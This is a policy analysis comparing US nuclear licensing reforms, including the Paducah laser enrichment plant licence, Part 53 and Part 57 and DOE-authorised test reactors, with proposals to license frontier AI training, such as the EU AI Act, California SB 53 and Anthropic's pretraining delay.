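GLE sent the NRC its environmental report in December 2024 and the rest of its application by June 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulatory milestone for US laser enrichment plant* (2026). *KY Uranium Enrichment Plant Gains License Approval* (gHale, 2026) dates the application 4 August 2025. The NRC probably began its formal review around then, because it issued the licence on 30 November 2026 and says the review took 16 months. The review finished two months ahead of schedule and took about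 half as long as the NRC's earlier reviews of commercial enrichment plants. The whole process, from the environmental report to the licence, took almost two years.

The staff recommended approval in a safety report and a full environmental statement. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) reports that GLE may produce up to 6 million SWU of enrichment and up to 2,000 tonnes of uranium restored to its natural uranium-235 level each year. The company plans to make ordinary reactor fuel with up to 5 per cent uranium-235 and a newer type with up to 8 per cent.

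The Paducah plant would have over a third more capacity than Urenco's in New Mexico. American reactor operators bought 12.7 million SWU in 2025 (Mercer, 2026, *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years*). At full output, the plant could therefore supply about 47 per cent of that amount.

The licence covers construction and operation, but section 193 bars GLE from starting the plant until it has passed an NRC inspection. Newsroom America's *NRC Licenses World's First Commercial Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Kentucky* (2026) reports that construction and operation remain subject to licence conditions and NRC inspections.

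Inspectors may face new problems at a laser plant. In 2013 the NRC was still working out with the Department of Energy whether international inspectors could do useful work there without seeing classified equipment.

The project has met some local criticism over transparency and the plant's effects on the environment, according to Focal News' *Federal Regulators Approve First New U.S. Uranium Enrichment Plant in 15 Years* (2026). Residents can read the environmental statement, but they can't examine everything the NRC's staff examined, because parts of the process have been secret since 2001.

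NRC chairman Ho Nieh welcomed the licence as a sign of the agency's commitment to "enabling the safe and secure deployment of innovative fuel cycle technologies". That sounds less neutral than the NRC claimed to be in 2013. By then the Department of Energy was also helping to pay for GLE's project. The NRC had said that the executive branch should decide whether it wanted laser enrichment, and the executive branch decided in favour, largely through funding and trade policy.

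GLE has begun preparing the site, and the Canadian uranium company Cameco has signed a long-term agreement to buy enrichment from it. GLE completed a large-scale demonstration at Wilmington in 2025 but is still scaling up the technology. It estimates that the plant will cost $1.76 billion and aims to start commercial production in 2030, two years after the last waivers for Russian imports end. It has not yet made a final investment decision, so this licence could go unused, as the one for Wilmington did.

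## Faster licences and ways round them, 2019 to 2026

The NRC reviewed the Paducah plant in 16 months, and Congress and the White House want it to license reactors just as quickly. Many developers think that needing a licence before starting a reactor has made new designs too slow and expensive to try. The government has been shortening the process since 2019, and has also given companies a way to start a test reactor without an NRC licence.

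### How much of the decline licensing explains

Texas, Utah and Last Energy, a company that develops small reactors, sued the NRC in 2024. Their *Complaint for Declaratory Relief and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* contains one of the harshest versions of this criticism. They write that the NRC does not so much regulate new construction as ensure that "it almost never happens", and they count only three new commercial reactors in the United States in 28 years.

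Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, engineers at two national laboratories, want to automate much of the correspondence between applicants and the NRC. In *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026), they use 1,236 documents from the NRC's files on advanced reactors to reconstruct a baseline review that takes 42 months and costs $89 million. They also report that the NRC charges about $318 for each hour of its professional staff's time, because it has to recover nearly all its budget in fees. Getting a small reactor design certified took NuScale Power 2 million hours of work and cost it over $500 million, and the review produced about 4,000 requests for more information.

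Only part of this was due to regulation. NuScale would have had to do much of the engineering under any rules, and it was still changing its design during the review. When it redesigned the valves in its emergency cooling system, both the company and the regulator had to redo a lot of work.

The main reply to the critics is that American companies stopped building reactors because reactors cost too much. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large new reactors, but the owners finished only two, at the Vogtle power station in Georgia, which started about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The owners of two others, in South Carolina, gave up in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. The price of natural gas fell by more than two-thirds between 2008 and 2012, which made gas-fired power stations much cheaper to run, and American electricity demand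 hardly grew for more than a decade after 2007. Enrichment companies had similar trouble. USEC got a licence for a large plant at Piketon and GLE got one for a large plant at Wilmington, but neither company built its plant.

So a licence was often not enough. But these cases don't show how many designs nobody proposed because the review looked too expensive, which is the loss critics care about most. The effects of licensing are also hard to separate from construction costs, because safety requirements make a reactor more expensive to build, and a company that changes a licensed design during construction may have to wait for an amendment. As a rough comparison, Finland and France have their own regulators, and each recently finished a large reactor more than ten years late. The NRC is therefore probably not the main reason for the overruns at large American plants.

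The critics have a stronger case when it comes to small reactors. A review costing $89 million adds $89 per kilowatt to the cost of a 1,000-megawatt power station, less than 1 per cent of what Vogtle cost per kilowatt. The same review would add $4,450 per kilowatt to a single 20-megawatt reactor, roughly the largest size at issue in the lawsuit. If a company could build fifty identical reactors after one review, the added cost would fall back to $89 per kilowatt. Much of the recent reform is meant to make this possible.

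### What applicants no longer have to do

The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act became law in January 2019 and required the NRC to write licensing rules that would suit any kind of reactor. The NRC had written its older rules for water-cooled reactors, so a company with a different design had to ask for exemptions from requirements that didn't fit it. The new rules, called Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association. A company that uses them should need far fewer exemptions, but it still has to show that its safety features work, through some combination of analysis, tests, prototypes and operating experience.

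The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 cut the hourly fees for advanced reactor applicants and required the NRC to develop a way of licensing microreactors, which are much smaller than ordinary power reactors. It also relaxed the ban on foreign ownership, so the NRC may now license reactors with owners from India or from OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies, if it finds no danger to security or public health. Aerotest's Sweden-based parent might not have had to sell its reactor under that rule.

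President Trump signed several executive orders on nuclear energy on 23 May 2025. In Order 14300, he told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to finish reviews of new reactors within 18 months. The order enforces the deadlines by capping the hourly fees that the NRC can collect. An executive order can't repeal the Atomic Energy Act, so a company still needs the same licence, but it should no longer face a review of unknown length and cost. Reviewers who are running out of time may accept an answer they would otherwise have questioned. The NRC can still refuse an incomplete application, though it would be doing so under a president who wants more reactors.

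The NRC had proposed nearly all the new rules by September 2026, including eight in July and August, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. One 553-page proposal would change the ordinary reactor rules. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports that it includes a new legal definition of "construction", which affects how much work a company can do at a site before it needs a permit. In October the NRC adopted a rule meant to settle most contested hearings in about a year and the simplest in about six months, Newsroom America reports. This would shorten the wait for applicants but give opponents less time to make their case.

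The most radical proposal is Part 57, which the NRC (2026) announced on 24 April. According to *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57* (Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy, 2026), an applicant would have to show that, in a broad range of accidents, nobody outside the site would receive more than 1 rem of radiation. The average American receives about that much from all sources in a year and a half. The reactor could contain at most 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium, and would need features such as cooling that works without pumps or operators. The NRC deliberately set no limit on power.

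For these reactors, the proposal would remove or reduce several of the usual requirements:

| | Usual two-step route | Proposed Part 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | One to build and another to run | One joint application |
| Chance for opponents to get a hearing | At each step | Once |
| When building can start | After the NRC issues a permit | Before the permit, if the design is a repeat |
| Operators | The NRC examines and licenses each one | The company trains and appoints them, if the reactor meets the dose limit without their help |
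| Inspectors | Usually at least two working full time at a power station | Visits for particular purposes |
| Emergency planning zone | Required around a power station | No traditional zone |

The last row comes from Pillsbury, a law firm. Part 57 was still only a proposal in October 2026. Under it, the NRC could issue a licence six months to a year after accepting an application, according to E&E News' *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing*. The NRC would still have to find that a finished reactor was ready before the owner could run it.

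Letting companies build before they have a permit reopens the argument between Justices Brennan and Douglas over the Detroit reactor. Douglas's worry about money already spent applies more strongly to Part 57, because the Detroit company had a provisional permit, while under Part 57 a company could start spending before the NRC had made any decision about the project. But the NRC's *Proposed Part 57* limits this to designs that somebody has already built and operated. The company also couldn't bring nuclear material to the site, so if the NRC refused permission, the company would have an expensive building but no working reactor.

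### Hermes and the Abilene reactor

Two recent projects used the older two-step route. Kairos Power, a California company, applied in autumn 2021 to build Hermes, a test reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Hermes will produce 35 megawatts of heat, and molten salt will cool its solid fuel. The NRC issued the construction permit in December 2023. It approved Hermes 2, a second Kairos test facility in Tennessee, in November 2024.

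Abilene Christian University in Texas applied in August 2022 to build a 1-megawatt research reactor whose fuel will be dissolved in molten salt. The Raleigh reactor also used dissolved fuel, but in water. Utility Dive reports that the university got its construction permit in September 2024.

Each permit took a little over two years. The main condition, as usual, is that both owners need an operating licence before they can run their reactors. They can settle parts of the design while they build, which would be much harder if they had to submit everything in one final application. Part 57's single application suits copies of a reactor that engineers already understand, but two steps may still work better for the first reactor of its kind.

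The NRC has kept issuing construction permits. In 2026 it granted its third permit of the year for an advanced reactor, a gas-cooled design planned for Long Mott, Texas (NRC 2026).

### Test reactors without an NRC licence

A company can avoid the NRC altogether if the Department of Energy authorises its reactor. Under section 110 of the Atomic Energy Act, nobody needs a licence to build or run a facility "under contract with and for the account of" the Commission. When Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, the department's predecessor inherited this exemption for its own work, and government laboratories have used it to run reactors ever since.

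Congress limited the exemption in the same 1974 law. Under section 202, the NRC must license the department's new demonstration reactors if they supply a power company's grid or are operated to demonstrate their "suitability for commercial application". Another of the May 2025 orders, number 14301, created a pilot programme that treats private test reactors as research under the department's control. It directed the department to approve at least three, with the goal of starting all three by 4 July 2026.

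This legal basis looks open to challenge. The companies pay for their own reactors, so it isn't obvious that they are building them for the department's account. They also hope to sell the designs, and a court might well decide that the tests demonstrate commercial suitability. The department's best defence is that an early experiment only shows whether a reactor works, and a company needs to know much more before it can sell one.

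In August 2025 the Department of Energy chose 11 projects from ten companies. In early June 2026 it announced the first reactor start, that of Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 at Idaho National Laboratory. Valar Atomics' Ward 250 followed on about 18 June, according to the Department of Energy (2026). *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026) reports that Deployable Energy's Unity was the third to start, at the end of the month. A fourth, Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X, started in Idaho early on 4 July. Aalo's president told the Department of Energy (2026) that the company had broken ground eight months before.

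Eight months is very fast, even though it leaves out the design work. But the department describes Mark-0, Ward 250 and Aalo-X as "zero-power" demonstrations, in which the chain reaction sustains itself but produces almost no heat. Such a test shows whether the engineers correctly predicted how the fuel and control system would behave. It shows little about whether the reactor can cool itself at full power, and cooling failed at NIST in 2021. A zero-power reactor also builds up very little radioactive material, so a lighter review is easier to justify.

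Like the old AEC, the department both promotes nuclear energy and decides whether these reactors are safe to start. In this case it also had a public deadline to meet. It has decades of experience with test reactors, but no independent regulator can overrule it.

A company that wants to sell its reactors still has to go to the NRC. Under a rule the NRC adopted in October 2026, it can rely on an earlier authorisation from the Department of Energy or the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) if the design has worked safely in tests, rather than prove from scratch that the safety features work. The company must explain how that authorisation satisfies the NRC's rules and address anything that has changed, such as the design or the site. gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, calls the rule the first major change to reactor regulations completed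 under order 14300.

The order says the NRC should consider only new risks and not revisit those the other departments have already addressed. The NRC says it will still evaluate safety independently. These two positions may conflict if NRC staff disagree with the earlier review. If a reactor has run only at zero power, the staff should still have plenty of new risks to examine, since most of the hard questions arise at full power.

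### Do very small reactors need a licence at all?

On 30 December 2024, Texas, Utah and Last Energy filed a suit in a federal court in Texas, arguing that the NRC has no power to license the smallest reactors.

The plaintiffs' argument depends on a 1954 change to the Atomic Energy Act. The 1946 Act covered any device that could use fissionable material, but Congress narrowed this to "utilization facilities", which have to matter to national security or public health and safety. The plaintiffs quote a draft AEC statement from May 1954 that welcomed the change because "certain small reactors" didn't need licensing. But in 1956 the AEC defined a utilization facility as any nuclear reactor, except those mainly for making plutonium or uranium-233, which come under a separate definition. The plaintiffs say it never explained why. As a result, Texas A&M University needs a federal licence for a 5-watt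 reactor.

The plaintiffs want the court to strike down the 1956 rule and have the NRC write a new one. They also want the court to declare that the universities' research reactors and Last Energy's planned power reactors are not utilization facilities. If they won, the owners would still need permission for the fuel, and states could regulate the reactors.

The history gives the plaintiffs a good argument, but the wording of the Act helps the NRC. A machine is a utilization facility if the Commission has determined "by rule" that it meets the test, which suggests that Congress wanted the regulator to decide which machines qualify. The AEC was openly processing an application for a 0.1-watt reactor in 1956, and Congress has not changed the definition since. In 1961 Brennan relied on similar reasoning when he accepted the AEC's reading of section 185. That reasoning is weaker now, because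 in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies. Judges may still consider how an agency has long read a law.

Striking down the rule could also go much further than the plaintiffs need. If a reactor is a utilization facility only because the rule defines it as one, then without the rule large reactors might not need a licence either. A court could avoid this by leaving the rule in force until the NRC replaced it.

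A Last Energy spokesperson told Nuclear News that the case would decide when a reactor is safe enough to need no federal licence (*Last Energy, Texas, Utah allege NRC overstepping in SMR regulation*, 2025). But *NRC lawsuit could hand states power over advanced reactors* (Camacho, 2025) reports that many in the industry fear a win for Last Energy. States would probably take over regulating these reactors, and a company selling one standard design across the country might have to satisfy dozens of regulators.

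The case has produced no known ruling on this question. In mid-2025 both sides said they had found possible ways to settle it, and Judge Jeremy Kernodle paused the case until 29 September, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Lawsuit challenging NRC’s SMR licensing paused until September* (2025). The plaintiffs may have less reason to continue, because Part 57 would make small reactors much easier to license and Last Energy is in the Department of Energy's programme. Valar Atomics, which joined the suit in 2025, has already started a reactor through that programme.

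### Where to set the threshold

Even if the plaintiffs are right that some reactors are too small to need a federal licence, somebody has to decide what "small" means. Power is the simplest measure, and it works well for accidents caused by heat, since a 5-watt reactor can hardly overheat in normal use. But it is a poor guide to how much dangerous material a reactor contains. A government test reactor in Idaho ran at almost no power but had tonnes of plutonium in its fuel stock.

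A limit on the amount of fuel deals with that problem, and inspectors can check it by weighing and sampling the fuel before the reactor starts. But the limit is the same however well the reactor is designed, and a limit chosen for safety may be useless for security. Ten tonnes of uranium enriched to 19.75 per cent, which would just meet Part 57's limit, contains almost 2 tonnes of uranium-235, nearly 200 times the amount at which the NRC's middle security category begins.

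A licensing threshold based on the harm from a bad accident would come closest to what the law is trying to prevent. But nobody can tell which side of the threshold a reactor falls on without analysing its safety, which is most of the work of a licensing review. If the company does the analysis and nobody checks it, the company in effect decides whether it needs a licence. Owners already make a similar judgement under section 50.59, and one of them, Aerotest, had no documents to justify its fuel changes. If the NRC checks every analysis, even the smallest reactors still need a federal review, as they do under Part 57. Part 57 uses the 1-rem limit to decide which applicants get an easier review, whereas the plaintiffs would use low risk to exempt reactors from licensing.

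A limit on each reactor can also leave a plant's total unlimited. Part 57 would allow 10 tonnes in each reactor, so a plant with twenty of them could hold 200 tonnes, about twice as much as a large power reactor. Twenty small reactors may still be safer than one large one because an accident in one need not spread to the others, but all twenty could have the same design mistake.

The separate fuel licence makes it less risky to set a high size threshold for reactor licences. Even if a very small reactor needed no licence, its owner would still need one for the enriched uranium, so the NRC would know about the reactor and could refuse the owner fuel. Without the fuel licence, a company could decide for itself that its reactor was too small to need a licence, and the NRC might not find out until something went wrong.

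## Proposals to license AI training, 2023 to 2026

No US federal law requires a company to get permission before it trains an AI model, however large the training run. Since 2023 several researchers have proposed such a requirement, and some have based their proposals on nuclear licensing. Other people would require permission only before a company releases a model to the public.

### Licensing development or deployment

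*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out the two options. Its 24 authors included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. It covered "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that could seriously threaten public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

Under a deployment licence, a developer could train such a model freely but would need permission to offer it widely, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a medicine. A development licence would require permission earlier. Before starting a new training run, the developer might have to show that it had assessed the risks and could protect the model from theft.

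Governments less often require approval at the development stage, but Anderljung and colleagues found examples outside nuclear energy. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone can test it, and most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government. Like the Atomic Energy Act, these rules apply even to people who sell nothing. The paper recommended licences only for the riskiest AI work, and warned that requiring them for the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the risks justified.

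Most of the prominent supporters of licensing in 2023 talked mainly about the release of models. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) collects some of their statements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that his company supported risk assessments before deployment as part of a licensing system. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences that would depend partly on testing before deployment. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, also wanted controls on models during development and on the computing power used.

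### A licence with several gates

Salvador proposed a much more detailed system, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration approves new aircraft designs. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would oversee any model a company planned to train with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a threshold no model had reached when Salvador wrote. The agency would follow each project from the first design until after release, and the company would need its approval to move from one phase to the next.

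To start training, the company would need a Training Authorization. Its application would have to contain:

- a full description of the model and its training data;
- a timetable, with the number of FLOP for each stage;
- forecasts of what the model would be able to do at several points during training;
- the safety measures the company would use during the run;
- evidence that the data centre could keep out thieves.

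The proposal relies heavily on these forecasts. The company would save copies of the model during training, test them and compare the results with its predictions. If the model was already as good as the best existing ones a third of the way through, for example, the agency could pause the run. The company would have reason to forecast accurately, because a low forecast would risk a pause and a high one would require it to pay for security it didn't need.

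While the model was training, the company and the agency would agree on what the company had to prove before release. After training, the company would run the tests, and the agency would decide whether to allow deployment and on what terms. Salvador also suggested that the government might start by requiring approval before release, and add approval before training once models became more attractive to thieves.

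The application resembles the hazard report that the AEC required from reactor builders in the 1950s. In both, the applicant predicts what could go wrong, and the regulator checks the prediction before the applicant spends most of the money. But reactor designers could use well-tested physics to calculate, at least roughly, how a chain reaction would behave. AI developers can predict a model's average performance from the amount of computation and data, but Salvador acknowledges that the available methods may not reveal new abilities that appear suddenly.

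### How well the nuclear comparison fits

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examined how American courts might treat a licensing system for AI training and release, using two parts of nuclear law as precedents. The first is the NRC's requirement for separate permits to build and operate a reactor, as well as built-in accident prevention. In AI, accident prevention could mean keeping a model on computers with no outside connection, so that nobody could copy its weights out. The second is the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules. A similar law could make certain research on powerful AI secret even if a private laboratory did it.

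A reactor's construction permit and operating licence are an awkward match for training and release. A reactor can't cause a radiation accident until somebody loads the fuel, so if the NRC refuses the operating licence, the reactor stays idle. But a model works once training ends, so even if the regulator refuses to allow its release, employees may still be able to use it and thieves to copy it. A permit to build the data centre would be closer to a construction permit, and permission to train would be closer to an operating licence.

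In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) compares training with centrifuge enrichment instead. The finished weights are software, but making them takes costly equipment and a lot of electricity, so a government can monitor and control training. This seems a better comparison, because enrichment, like training, is the step that creates the dangerous product.

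But much of the argument depends on size, and in size a large training run looks more like the older diffusion plants. Belfield thought a run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, ten thousand times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4, and need 5,000 megawatts, nearly as much as the AEC's three diffusion plants together. Belfield accepts that the case for the proposal would be weaker if better algorithms made powerful models much cheaper to train, or if companies could spread a run over many sites, because training could then become as hard to spot as a small centrifuge plant.

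Belfield expected licensing to develop gradually. Companies would first have to tell the government about large training runs they planned, then submit a risk assessment for each one, and eventually wait for approval. The government could keep advanced chips from companies that didn't take part, as the AEC could once withhold fuel from reactor owners.

### The case for acting before training

The main argument for a development licence is that a model can do harm before its developer releases it, because somebody could steal the weights or an employee could leak them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and Anderljung and colleagues report that users had posted them on several websites within a week. The leak shows how quickly a company can lose control of the weights, although it followed a limited release and so isn't evidence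 that models leak during training.

Developers also use models themselves before release, and may never release some of them. A company could, for example, use a model privately to make inventions and sell only the inventions. By late 2026 the AI company Anthropic had decided to restrict one kind of internal use. According to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

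The risk of theft is a better reason to require a licence for training than a company's internal use of the model. The company has to secure its data centre before there is anything worth stealing in it, and a regulator that checks the security only afterwards may be too late. Internal use doesn't by itself justify a licence to train, because a law could require permission after training ends and before the company first uses the model.

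Cost is another reason to require a license before training. Salvador put the cost of training the most capable models in 2024 at over $100 million and expected a billion-dollar run by 2027. A regulator that first sees a model after its developer has spent a billion dollars training it would face the same pressure to approve it that Justice Douglas feared in the Detroit reactor case.

### The case against

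The most basic objection to licensing training is that nobody knows exactly how dangerous a model will be until it exists. Anderljung and colleagues give models' unexpected abilities as a reason to regulate early, but the same unpredictability means that a regulator deciding early might refuse a harmless model or approve a dangerous one.

This objection is strong against requiring proof of safety before training, but much weaker against a licence that checks what a company can show in advance, such as its security and its plans for testing the model during the run and stopping if something goes wrong. In the Detroit case, Brennan similarly let the AEC postpone its final safety finding until after construction. An AI regulator would have less room to postpone its finding, because some of the danger would be present as soon as the model was finished.

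Licensing could also slow useful research, including research on making AI safer. Anderljung and colleagues worried about this, about small developers, who might need subsidies to comply, and about regulation's potential to increase the power of established companies. A high FLOP threshold would exempt most researchers, but it would have to change over time, because companies keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computation. Salvador notes that a model from late 2023 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

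Belfield replies that few companies can afford these runs anyway, and that complying would cost only a small fraction of their spending. That is probably true of the fees and paperwork, but delay could hurt them much more. Even the NRC's quick review of the Paducah laser plant took 16 months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A regulator that worked at the NRC's pace would in effect stop development.

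Foreign competition makes delay even riskier. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). An American licensing requirement could therefore end that lead without preventing dangerous models from being built. The AEC faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when it stopped private centrifuge research in the United States while European governments kept developing centrifuges.

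Some people who want much stricter limits agree that one country acting alone would not be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably need an agreement with China. Belfield proposes an international agency to inspect data centres, with advanced chips available only to countries that accept its rules. A domestic licence could still protect American models from theft, and foreign competitors are among the likely thieves.

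### What the law requires in late 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to notify the US government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, including planned ones, and to report their security measures and safety test results. Developers didn't need the government's approval to proceed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, also relies on notice. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a general-purpose model has taken, or will take, more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The notice can therefore arrive before training starts, but the developer can go ahead without a reply. The Commission can later order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

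California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, mainly requires developers to produce documents. The largest developers must send California summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. Most rules on releasing models would not cover this internal use. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which was due to take effect in January 2027.

In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying their most powerful models. In late November 2026, Amodei was still urging Congress to pass a law on frontier AI.

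| Measure | Size of training run | Main duties | Permission to train? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Notify the government of runs; report on security and tests | No |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission; keep technical documents; assess and reduce serious risks | No |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish safety plans and reports; report serious incidents | No |
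| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish safety plans; report serious incidents | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Take part in federal testing before deployment | No |

### A clear grant of power from Congress

An American president probably couldn't create a training licence by executive order. Mark and Scher cite the "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan that would have pushed power companies away from coal. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so a court would very likely treat AI licensing as a major question.

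Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government obtain supplies for national defence. Mark and Scher think the law might let the government demand information about training runs. They doubt it could support a licence, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies and not to restrict what companies make. Nobody challenged the order in court before Trump revoked it.

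Congress avoided this problem in 1954 by writing the ban on unlicensed reactors into the Act itself, so the AEC never had to argue that it had the basic power to require licenses. The lawsuit by Texas, Utah and Last Energy challenges only which reactors the ban covers, a question Congress left to the AEC. An AI law could likewise explicitly ban unlicensed training above a certain size and let the agency adjust that threshold. It would be safer if Congress also said what the agency should consider when adjusting it.

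Licensing AI training would be politically harder than licensing reactors was. Before 1954 private companies could hardly own reactors, so a licence gave them something they wanted. AI companies can already train whatever models they like, and a licence would take away some of that freedom.

### Free speech

A developer might argue that a training licence violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect the algorithms that people write to train a model, because engineers read them and use them to exchange ideas. They doubt that courts would protect the model's weights, which are machine instructions that no human can read.

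Their main precedent is the *Bernstein* case of the 1990s, in which an academic wanted to publish an encryption program without a government licence. The courts protected his source code, which people can read, but an appeals court did not extend that protection to the object code that a computer runs. The Supreme Court has never decided the question.

If courts did treat a licence as a restriction on speech, the licence could still be lawful. The agency would generally need clear standards and would have to decide promptly, courts would have to be able to review its decisions, and the government would have to justify any refusal. The last condition would be a big change from nuclear practice, in which the applicant has to justify the request. An AI agency under these rules couldn't let an application lapse, as the AEC was ready to do with the Armour laboratory's uranium request in 1959.

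These safeguards matter less if a rule applies regardless of what the speech is about, which may favour licensing training over licensing release. An agency can count FLOP and inspect locks without looking at anything the model writes, whereas safety testing before release usually involves judging the model's answers. A court might see that testing as regulating content and demand a much stronger justification. Mark and Scher think the government could still meet that standard for a narrow purpose, such as stopping a model from explaining how to make biological weapons.

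Requiring AI research to be kept secret would be much harder to defend. To stop somebody from publishing, the government has to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The 1979 *Progressive* case is the only one in which a court directly considered the "born classified" rule, and it doesn't bind other courts. When Congress wrote that rule in 1946, atomic bombs had destroyed two cities and much of the important work was already secret. AI researchers have published a great deal, and Mark and Scher note that no comparable AI disaster has given the government evidence of the danger. They also think secrecy would be hard to enforce, because people can share AI research, and even begin developing AI, on a personal computer.

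### Slow rulemaking

Even with a clear law, an agency's rules could be out of date by the time they take effect. Mark and Scher describe the usual steps for an important regulation. The White House may take up to 90 days to review the proposal, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House may take another 90 days to review the final version. For a normal rule, these steps can take up to seven or eight months, not counting the time the agency needs to write the rule and answer comments. If the agency wants companies to fill in a standard form, getting it approved can take more than 200 days.

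They want Congress to exempt the new agency from much of this. Agencies can already skip public comment for "good cause", such as an emergency, but courts interpret that exception narrowly. A broad exemption would let the agency change its rules faster, but it would also make errors in them more likely, since public comment is one way agencies find their mistakes.

The AEC took about eighteen months to bring its full reactor rules into effect. Salvador estimated that AI developers release a new generation of models every one to two years, so an AI agency that took as long could miss a whole generation. The AEC coped by using interim arrangements and writing rules that required only "reasonable assurance" of safety, which left the details to its experts and to the conditions in each licence. An AI agency could do the same, and change licence conditions from one training run to the next without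 rewriting its general rules. But it would have to explain each decision well enough to satisfy a court that the decision wasn't arbitrary, which is difficult when the tests keep changing.

Congress would also have to specify what rights a company gets with permission to train. Mark and Scher warn that a developer might claim a right to finish or release a model and demand a formal process before the government revoked that right. In the Detroit case, the Supreme Court treated the construction permit as giving no right to an operating licence. An AI law could state directly that permission to train gives no right to release the model.

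### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next training run. The company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and Lotz reports him as saying that the company would wait longer if it needed to. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) continued the argument of *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which had called that September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly.

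The company set a standard for security and alignment, decided that it hadn't yet met the standard, and held back the training run. Salvador wanted a government agency to carry out the same kind of check. The company's decision shows that a leading developer can stop before a model exists and thinks it can judge some of the risks in advance.

It isn't a licence, though, because Anthropic wrote the standard and will decide for itself when the standard is met. The company can lawfully lower the standard or start early, and no outside authority has to agree that the new security works. Its competitors don't have to wait. A reactor owner can't lawfully start the reactor without meeting the NRC's conditions, however confident the owner is and whatever its competitors are doing.

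The four companies that stopped their centrifuge research in the 1960s are a closer comparison, since they also stopped without a formal order. But the AEC had asked them to stop, and Anthropic faced no such pressure from a regulator.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already objected in September to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race it wanted to slow down and was about to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, as Karpf was willing to assume, the company has a financial interest in how long the delay lasts and what rules its competitors face.

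Amodei wants the law to go further than Anthropic's own promises. He proposed federal legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a "speed limit" on using AI to build better AI, and pacing frontier AI development more generally. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the legal speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to be stricter. Under nuclear safety law, by contrast, the NRC licenses reactors for the whole country and states cannot set stricter safety rules.

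## Could these controls hold back a training run?

We can test which nuclear controls might work for AI training by applying each one to the same hypothetical run. In this example, a company trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so we assume these average 40 per cent of their maximum speed. The run then takes about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly three times the threshold in the California and New York laws.

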